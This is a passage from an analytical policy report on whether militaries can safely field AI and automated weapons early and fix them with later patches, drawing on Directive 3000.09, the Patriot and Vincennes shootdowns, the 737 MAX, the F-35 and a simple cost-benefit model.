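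The senior review does not cover weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, or supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. These weapons still need testing after a change. The directive does not apply at all to unarmed systems, cyber operations or AI that is not part of a weapon. A model that recommends targets to a headquarters could therefore fall outside it, even though a bad recommendation can kill people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recommends treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

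The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements, which are in a separate section, but senior officials no longer have to confirm before fielding that the testing is adequate.

NSPM-11 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing. His office published six questions he wanted answered by June 26, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

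### Little public information

The public learns much less about changes to weapons than about car recalls. DOT&E publishes an annual report with findings on major programs, but the department has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress required periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The department must also tell Congress about any waiver of the directive within 30 days, including the waiver's reason and duration, according to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

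These reports go to lawmakers, who may not be able to discuss them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses that are not weapons. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

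### Faster fielding and fewer testers

Officials and suppliers have complained for decades that the US Department of Defense buys software the way it buys ships, fixing requirements years before anyone uses the product. In 2020 the department created the software acquisition pathway, which lets programs skip much of this process. Programs must field working software within a year of first committing money and then deliver improvements at least once a year, using automated testing throughout. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software in weapons and business systems.

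Frequent releases can make software safer, because engineers who change a small amount of code at a time can more easily find and reverse the change that caused a new fault. Directive 3000.09 also applies whatever purchasing route a program takes. But if each release needs safety testing, testers on a program that releases software monthly instead of yearly have to meet 12 deadlines a year instead of one.

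In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He said this would save more than $300 million a year and end duplicate work. The services still have their own test agencies, so the cut did not halve the number of tests. But under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E decides what further testing a changed weapon needs, and its staff now have less time to examine each program just as the department is trying to release software more often.

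In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth went further, writing that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he also gave commanders a general rule: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

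Hegseth's claim may be right in some cases. A drone detector that misses one target in ten is probably better for troops under attack than no detector. But the memo applies the same judgment to every system before anyone knows what the hazard is. MIL-STD-882E requires an official to consider each hazard separately, because the harm from delay and the harm from a mistake vary widely. The strategy doesn't repeal that standard, but an official who refuses to accept a risk now has to explain the delay to a secretary who has already said that delay is worse.

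The strategy also requires the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the "latest models" to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes a requirement to make deployment possible in that time, though some coverage described it as an order to deploy every new model within 30 days. The same office must report every month on how fast its main projects are deploying AI.

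Thirty days is enough for some tests but not others. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one task in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tasks in a row without a serious error. That is 100 tasks a day, which is easy if a computer can grade the answers but much harder if an intelligence officer has to check each one or soldiers have to use the model in an exercise. A new model may also fail at tasks its predecessor handled well, so testers cannot simply reuse the old results. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so testers may have several new models to test at once.

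NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and also requires rigorous testing. The department had 120 days to draft standard methods for testing and monitoring AI. The draft was due in early October, nine months after the 30-day target for deployment.

Other changes in 2026 put fewer people in charge of buying and using drones. In July Hegseth ordered that a single manager for uncrewed systems be appointed, reporting directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A November 30 memo describes its mission as rapidly building and sustaining uncrewed forces, and its planners want Congress to give it the power to buy equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command that buys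 its own drones and directs their use would hear about faults quickly, but it would also have less reason to reject software it had ordered and urgently wanted.

### F-35s delivered before their software was ready

The F-35 fighter shows how hard it can be to finish software after building the aircraft that needs it. Technology Refresh 3 gave the jet a faster processor, more memory and a new cockpit display, all needed for many planned weapons and sensors. Lockheed Martin started building jets with the new hardware while the software to run it was still unstable. In July 2023 the US government stopped accepting these jets, and Lockheed had to park them at its factory.

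F-35 deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software that was good enough for training pilots but not for combat. The government withheld about $5 million per jet until Lockheed delivered the full capability, which officials first expected in 2025 and then in 2026. All 110 F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, according to a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

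The government had two of the protections that were missing in the 737 MAX case. It knew the software was unfinished, and it kept the jets out of combat until the work was done. Pilots could train in them while older F-35s covered operations. The withheld money also gave Lockheed a reason to finish. But the software was still late, and the services accumulated more jets they could not send to war as the delay continued. In a crisis, a commander short of aircraft would have a strong reason to use them anyway.

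### Patriot batteries and the second friendly-fire loss

The Patriot air defense system killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

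A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were so broad that the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery lacked some of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the airspace. Fixing the classification software would have removed only one of these causes.

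After the Tornado loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, ten days after the Tornado loss, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

After the Tornado loss, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire automatically, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready while deciding what to do. The battery was still set to fire automatically, so readying the launchers was enough to fire the missiles. Like the FAA's emergency directive on the 737 MAX, the precaution left the dangerous automation in place and depended on people understanding exactly how it would react.

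In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the losses. It found that crews mostly ran the Patriot automatically and had learned to trust its software. This way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 Patriot units were in the area, so the radars had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could cause a disaster. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system made fewer than one such error per million observations, testers would have needed about three million observations without an error, more than any exercise before the war could have provided.

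The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better communication between units and more human control over firing. The Army also released software that could better distinguish types of target. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army after the losses, concluded years later that training remained a problem and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

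Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised systems that defend a base against missiles from senior review, even though a system of this kind, the Patriot, killed the three airmen. The exemption makes sense because nobody can approve each shot by hand during a mass missile attack. But it also means that senior officials don't have to review changes to the software that distinguishes friendly aircraft from missiles, so the responsibility falls mainly on the service's own testers.

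### A tanker with a safer version of MCAS

Boeing also put a form of MCAS in the KC-46, a US Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The software helps keep the tanker's handling consistent as its weight and balance shift when it moves and transfers fuel. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, the Air Force reviewed the tanker and said that its version compared two sensors and that the pilot's inputs overrode it. In September 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing's engineers had also limited the system's power to move the tail.

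The Air Force therefore did not need to ground its tankers for an emergency redesign. Public accounts of the tanker's version are brief and come largely from the Air Force and people familiar with the design, so they are not strong evidence of how it would handle every fault. But they make the single sensor on the 737 MAX harder to excuse, because Boeing had already found a safer way to do a similar job. A reviewer who compared the two designs before the MAX carried passengers would have had reason to ask why it relied on one sensor.

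The tanker had other problems that the Air Force chose to fix later. It accepted the first KC-46 in January 2019 despite known faults in the cameras and screens that the crew use to guide the refueling boom. In some light, the operator could scrape the receiving aircraft without noticing. The Air Force could withhold up to $28 million per tanker, and in 2020 Boeing agreed to provide a redesigned vision system, expected in 2023. By 2025 the expected date was the summer of 2027. That delay would leave crews with the original equipment for at least eight years, even though Boeing was bound to fix it and the Air Force was withholding money.

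### Britain's regulator inside the defence ministry

After losing an aircraft to a hazard its safety review had missed, Britain separated the people who approve military aircraft from those who buy and fly them. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during or after air-to-air refueling and ignited on a hot pipe.

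The ministry had commissioned a safety case, a structured argument that an aircraft is safe enough to fly, which should have found this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led an independent review, reported in October 2009 that the safety case was badly done. It left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. People at the ministry and its contractors had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganizations, during which managers paid more attention to budgets than to airworthiness.

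He recommended a strong, independent regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened in April 2010. It writes the airworthiness rules for British military aircraft, certifies new types, and checks that the people responsible follow the rules. The MAA must approve any major change to an aircraft's design. Minor changes do not need separate approval, so someone must still judge which changes are major.

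The rules also make named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A duty holder must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must stop flying if it isn't. In the US system, an acquisition official accepts the most serious risks with the users' agreement, while the British system gives the main responsibility to the commander whose crews will be in the aircraft.

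The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) remains part of the Ministry of Defence, now within the Defence Safety Authority. It can examine classified equipment that a civilian regulator might not be cleared to see, and its staff understand military flying. But it depends on the ministry for its budget, and the defence secretary can override its rules when operations require it. A government determined to take a risk can still do so, although the MAA can force the ministry to make that decision explicitly.

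Britain's separate rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI systems from design to retirement, including changes after fielding, and require each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. An AI system that flies an aircraft must also meet the Military Aviation Authority's rules. No equivalent regulator approves each major update to a model that recommends targets from a headquarters computer, so its safety depends much more on officers inside the organization that wants to use it.

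## Which lessons carry over to military AI

Researchers have compared Tesla, Boeing and the Patriot before, mostly to explain why people rely on automation that then fails them. Their findings are also relevant to whether armed forces can make up for weak testing by patching systems later.

### Earlier comparisons of cars, aircraft and weapons

The closest comparison is a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines Tesla's Autopilot, the 737 MAX and two US air defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The paper notes that Tesla's recall update came without training, and that owners could skip the written summary and ignore some of the new safety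 features. It concludes that Boeing had told pilots too little about MCAS. It recommends standards for what users must understand, and clear explanations whenever a maker departs from a design that users already know.

Patriot and Aegis work in much the same way, and either can fire without human action if the crew choose that mode. The Army told Patriot crews to use the automatic mode by default, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying each radar contact. Even so, in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. Kahn and colleagues concluded that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

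*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, treats the Vincennes shootdown as partly a software problem. Ding argues that software can meet every written requirement and still fail its users, for instance by making vital information hard to find. If he is right, a better display might have helped, but testing the software against its original requirements would not have shown that the crew needed one.

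An earlier article in Breaking Defense blamed the Patriot, Tesla and Airbus accidents on the moment when a person has to take over from the machine. It quoted an Army general, Michael Vane, on the difficulty of staying alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a law that would give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defense. The Autopilot crashes suggest that five seconds guarantees little, since in 59 of them the driver had at least that long to see the hazard and still hit it.

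Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who criticized the Autopilot recall, used to fly fighters for the US Navy. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argued that certifying a weapon beforehand matters more than having a person control it at the moment of firing. She proposed that a senior official certify that the target is legitimate, and that the makers and the military prove that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no system using machine learning to find moving ones did. People perform poorly in some of these situations. In 1994, US F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings conceded that nobody had worked out how to certify either cars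 or weapons in this way.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, used 2023 crash data from California to show that developers had not anticipated the causes of most self-driving car crashes. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind after the self-driving car braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. Another third followed unexpected actions by other road users. The problems developers had expected, missed detections and bad planning, accounted for the remaining 17 percent. This helps the case for early use, because driving on real roads exposed problems that simulations had missed. Cummings wants governments to get the same benefit from physical test ranges, where they can test AI under realistic conditions before anyone's life depends on it.

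Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, called for a moratorium on weapons controlled by generative AI until researchers can model and predict its errors. Some of her evidence is weaker than the rest. She links phantom braking in Teslas to several deaths, but she cites the Autopilot investigation, and NHTSA closed its separate phantom braking investigation without finding a crash. Her doubts about generative AI rest partly on tests of GPT-4, and newer models have made her claim that such systems cannot do mathematics reliably out of date. Her main worry does not depend on those tests, because a model can perform very well on average and still make mistakes that nobody can predict.

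### Conditions for correcting a system in use

The civilian regulators had several advantages that a military system may lack, especially in war.

| Condition | Cars | Airliners | Military AI in peace | Military AI in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body can stop use | NHTSA can order a recall, but seldom does | The FAA can ground a model at once | Rarely; Britain's aviation regulator comes closest | Commanders decide, under pressure to continue |
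| Reliable reports of failures | Public complaints and crash reports, with gaps | Flight recorders and published investigations | Good records from exercises, mostly secret | Destroyed equipment and few investigations |
| The option to wait | Drivers can steer for themselves | Airlines can fly other models | Older equipment can usually fill in | Troops may have no substitute |
| Tolerable harm before the fix | Yes for a dented bumper, no for highway crashes | No, since one crash can kill more than 150 people | Yes, if the system stays in training | Depends on how many people die without it |
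| A change small enough to analyze | Sometimes | Yes for MCAS, though the review took 20 months | Yes for fixed rules, seldom for neural networks | The same, with less time |

Armed forces could create an outside check in peacetime, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction. *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) reports that a restructuring cut the resources of the Pentagon's operational test office by 80 percent. Schmidt and Guertin had both recently run the office, which could not ground a weapon even before the cuts.

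ARI argues that once the military buys a system, the program gains supporters, units come to depend on it, and doctrine adapts to it. The group therefore wants suppliers to demonstrate robustness and list known failures before they win a contract. That would catch some bad designs early, but later updates will replace the software certified at the contract stage, so a major change would need a new certificate.

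Although a unit under attack cannot wait for an inspector, its commanders can agree in advance on what would make them switch a system off, such as the software labeling a single friendly aircraft as hostile. After the Tornado loss in 2003, Patriot crews had only an improvised precaution, and it failed ten days later.

Secrecy makes public recalls impossible for many weapons. An army can't announce that its drones mistake a certain truck for a missile launcher, because the enemy could buy the same truck and exploit the error. But an armed force can still set reporting deadlines, record completed fixes and allow outside investigation, as in a recall, without publishing any of it. It would lose the help of outsiders such as the journalists and consumer groups who tested the Autopilot update. Cummings points out that militaries do not share information about their AI problems, whereas airlines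 and manufacturers solved many early problems with cockpit automation by sharing accident reports.

Combat also destroys evidence. An attack drone normally blows itself up, and jamming may cut its link before then. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that units in Ukraine have reduced the quality of the images their drones transmit, to avoid detection. Engineers may therefore have little record of the input the software received before it failed. Jamming can also keep an over-the-air update from reaching a drone, so the troops closest to the enemy may be the last to receive it.

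Patches can arrive too late for more ordinary reasons. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but did not prioritize the upgrade because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Knowing how soldiers used the Patriot would have helped more than writing the patch faster.

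The option to wait exists mostly in peacetime. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, expects a war against an equal opponent to remove most political and bureaucratic barriers to military AI, but not all the technical ones. He warns that it may then be too late to make the necessary changes. This is a good reason to do the slow testing in peacetime, while militaries can use older equipment instead.

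The harm that faulty software can do to troops and civilians before a fix arrives depends heavily on how often the military uses it. Steckler cites an official's figures for Maven, a Pentagon system that helps find targets. Computer vision raised its pace from fewer than 100 targeting processes a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. At that pace, a model that made a serious error in one of every 1,000 targeting processes would make five a day, or 150 in a month spent waiting for a patch. Human analysts might catch many of these errors, but they have less time for each target as the pace rises.

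### Rechecking a rule and rechecking a neural network

The redesigned MCAS follows fixed rules, so engineers can predict what changing one of them will do. If Boeing raised the shutdown threshold for sensor disagreement from 5.5 degrees to 7, MCAS would respond differently only when the sensors disagreed by an amount in that range. Engineers could focus new tests there and repeat older tests to check for unexpected effects elsewhere. Fixed rules make a precise review possible but do not guarantee a good one, as the original MCAS showed.

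Engineers cannot isolate a change to a neural network in this way. The network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, and retraining can alter all of them. Suppose a drone's recognition software mislabels 500 of 10,000 test images, and a retrained version mislabels only 300. The new version is better on average, but it may have corrected 400 old mistakes and made 200 on images that the old version got right. If many of those 200 images show ambulances, the update could be a disaster despite its better score. Waymo had a similar problem when a release that changed how its cars predicted traffic broke their handling of school buses.

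Testers can look for these regressions by running both versions on the same images and examining every new mistake. As with a new model, they need about 3,000 cases without a new mistake to be confident that retraining turned fewer than one in 1,000 correct answers into wrong ones. The same assurance for each of 40 combinations of target, weather and terrain requires 120,000 cases. The images also have to resemble the place where the drone will fight. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different.

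Steckler notes that the best object detection models that run on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, so a good laboratory result is not enough to approve a drone for use. Even Waymo's cars, which can carry much larger sensors and batteries than a drone, need remote staff to help them on familiar streets.

Some software also keeps learning while people use it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) concludes that nobody can test such software exhaustively, because its behavior changes as it takes in new data. A military can avoid part of this problem by freezing the model between releases, but the model then adapts more slowly.

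Even with conventional software, engineers struggle to retest every update. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power and a Tesla update that owners said often disabled Autopilot. To find a faster way to catch such faults, the researchers simulated cruise control and lane keeping with seven vehicles in 22 driving scenarios. Their 224 tests took 59 hours to run, and a manufacturer might have to repeat them for many combinations of old and new software.

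Their method first runs the tests that the old software came closest to failing. To save more time, it can skip vehicles that behaved much like the others in the same scenario and run only the worst case. They tried this on five updates that made the controllers fail some tests. The fastest setting saved 26 to 30 percent of the testing time. It caught every failure for one update but missed 68 percent of the failures for another, which made the lane-keeping software plan seven steps ahead instead of 30.

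Testers would still have found eight of that update's 25 failures, which is enough to stop the release. But engineers might then fix only those eight and miss a different cause behind the other 17. The method also works less well when an update substantially changes the system's behavior, because the old software's near misses are then a poorer guide to where the new software will fail. Bombarda and colleagues studied conventional controllers. Choosing a small set of tests is likely to be harder for a retrained network, which may fail where the old version had no trouble.

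Engineers can recover some of the simplicity of MCAS by putting fixed rules around a neural network. For example, a rule could stop a drone from firing outside a set area, whatever its recognition software reports. Testers can check that rule in the same way after each retraining, but it does not protect a civilian truck inside the area. Keeping the previous model on board also helps, because a unit can return to it if the new one malfunctions, as Tesla's customers did after the false braking of October 2021.

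### The case for fielding early

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made an influential case for speed in *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), which called speed and cycle time the most important measures for managing software. The Pentagon bought software so slowly that the troops' needs and the enemy's tactics had often changed by the time it arrived. The board saw this delay as a danger in itself. It wanted the Pentagon to be able to field a first version within six months and improve it every three months. "Faster reduces risk", the board wrote, because developers have to concentrate on the essential functions and users can report trouble sooner.

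Ding's case studies support part of this argument. When soldiers see a system only near the end of its development, it is usually too late or too expensive to change the design. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect could land on it and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it. Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles. The military used its programs in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. This is good evidence for involving soldiers early, but developers can do that on a test range without sending an unfinished weapon into combat.

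The Defense Innovation Board made an exception for weapons in its argument for speed in software development. A draft of its *DIB Metrics for Software Development* (2018) says that safety, target discrimination and timing require extensive analysis and testing before deployment, both in simulation and on ground rigs that reproduce an aircraft's systems. The argument for speed therefore suits a program that schedules tanker flights much better than one that selects targets.

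Supporters of early fielding can fairly reply that an enemy does not wait for certification, and that a force that insists on perfect software may lose to one with more software of lower quality. But an enemy's haste does not show that one's own software works. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns that countries may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems if they believe they are in a race. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, with its rule that "speed wins", makes this warning more pressing.

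Less testing may not speed up adoption. Schmidt and Guertin argue that commanders hesitate to rely on a system when nobody can tell them its limits. They suggest that front-line units try small, reversible updates alongside proven equipment under controlled conditions. They also doubt that the car industry's virtual testing can carry over unchanged to the battlefield, where equipment from many contractors has to work together against an opponent who adapts.

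Frequent updates require a test organization that can keep up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Advocates of early fielding especially should want this fixed, because their plan depends on finding faults quickly and correcting them properly.

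### When fielding early pays

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the patch. Suppose an armed force can field a system now or test it for another m months. Fielding it now pays if

b·m > λH[τ + (1 − q)(L − τ)].

On the left, b is the benefit per month, so the force gains b·m by having the system m months sooner. On the right, λ is the number of failures per month and H is the harm from each, so λH is the expected harm per month. The force bears that harm for τ months while engineers prepare a patch. The patch works with probability q. If it doesn't, the harm continues for the rest of the service life, L.

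The formula assumes that waiting would have removed the fault, that troops keep using the system throughout, and that engineers get only one attempt at a patch.

Suppose a hypothetical drone defense system saves one life a month and could enter service a year early, saving 12 more lives. A fault makes it shoot down a friendly aircraft once every ten months on average, killing five people each time, for an expected half a death a month. The system stays in service for five years. The table shows the expected deaths from the fault.

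| Time to a patch | 90% chance it works | 70% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 6 months | 5.7 | 11.1 | 16.5 |
| 20 months | 12.0 | 16.0 | 20.0 |

Early fielding is worthwhile only if the expected loss is below 12 lives. Even an instant patch would not justify it if the patch had only a 50 percent chance of working, because the expected loss would still be 15 lives. Improving a patch's chance of working can also justify a long delay. If a patch takes six months and has a 70 percent chance of working, the force should accept another six months of work to raise that chance to 80 percent.

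The example also shows how a bad patch can stay in service for years. Even with the fault, the system saves twice as many people as it kills, so a commander with no alternative would be right to keep using it. But the force is worse off than it would have been with the sound system it could have had a year later. Engineers could reduce the loss by trying again, but only if someone notices that the first patch failed. NHTSA has spent more than 31 months investigating whether Tesla's Autopilot patch worked.

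The result changes if further testing might have missed the fault. Suppose testing had only a 40 percent chance of finding it, and troops would otherwise have found and patched it in the same way later. The expected loss of life from fielding early then falls to roughly 40 percent of each figure in the table, or eight lives at most, and the benefit of early fielding outweighs the loss in every case. This is a strong argument for early use when faults appear only in the field, like the rear-end crashes in Cummings's data. It does not justify releasing the original MCAS, because proper analysis could have exposed that fault beforehand.

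In peacetime there are few attacks to stop, so the benefit, b, is close to zero and the force gains little by skipping tests. If the same system saved five lives a month in a war, having it a year early would save 60 lives, far more than any loss in the table.

But an enemy can also raise the failure rate. Fog affects a Tesla's cameras by chance, while an opponent who learns what makes a weapon misfire will try to recreate those conditions. ARI lists corrupted training data, deceptive inputs and electronic warfare among the possible methods. An opponent who captures drones from before and after an update may discover the flaw by comparing them.

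If the enemy could cause one failure a month from the start, every loss in the table would be ten times higher. Even with 60 lives to gain, early fielding would be worthwhile only if engineers could deliver a patch within about six months and the patch had a 90 percent chance of working. Until the patch arrived, the system would kill as many people as it saved, so the troops would lose nothing by switching it off.
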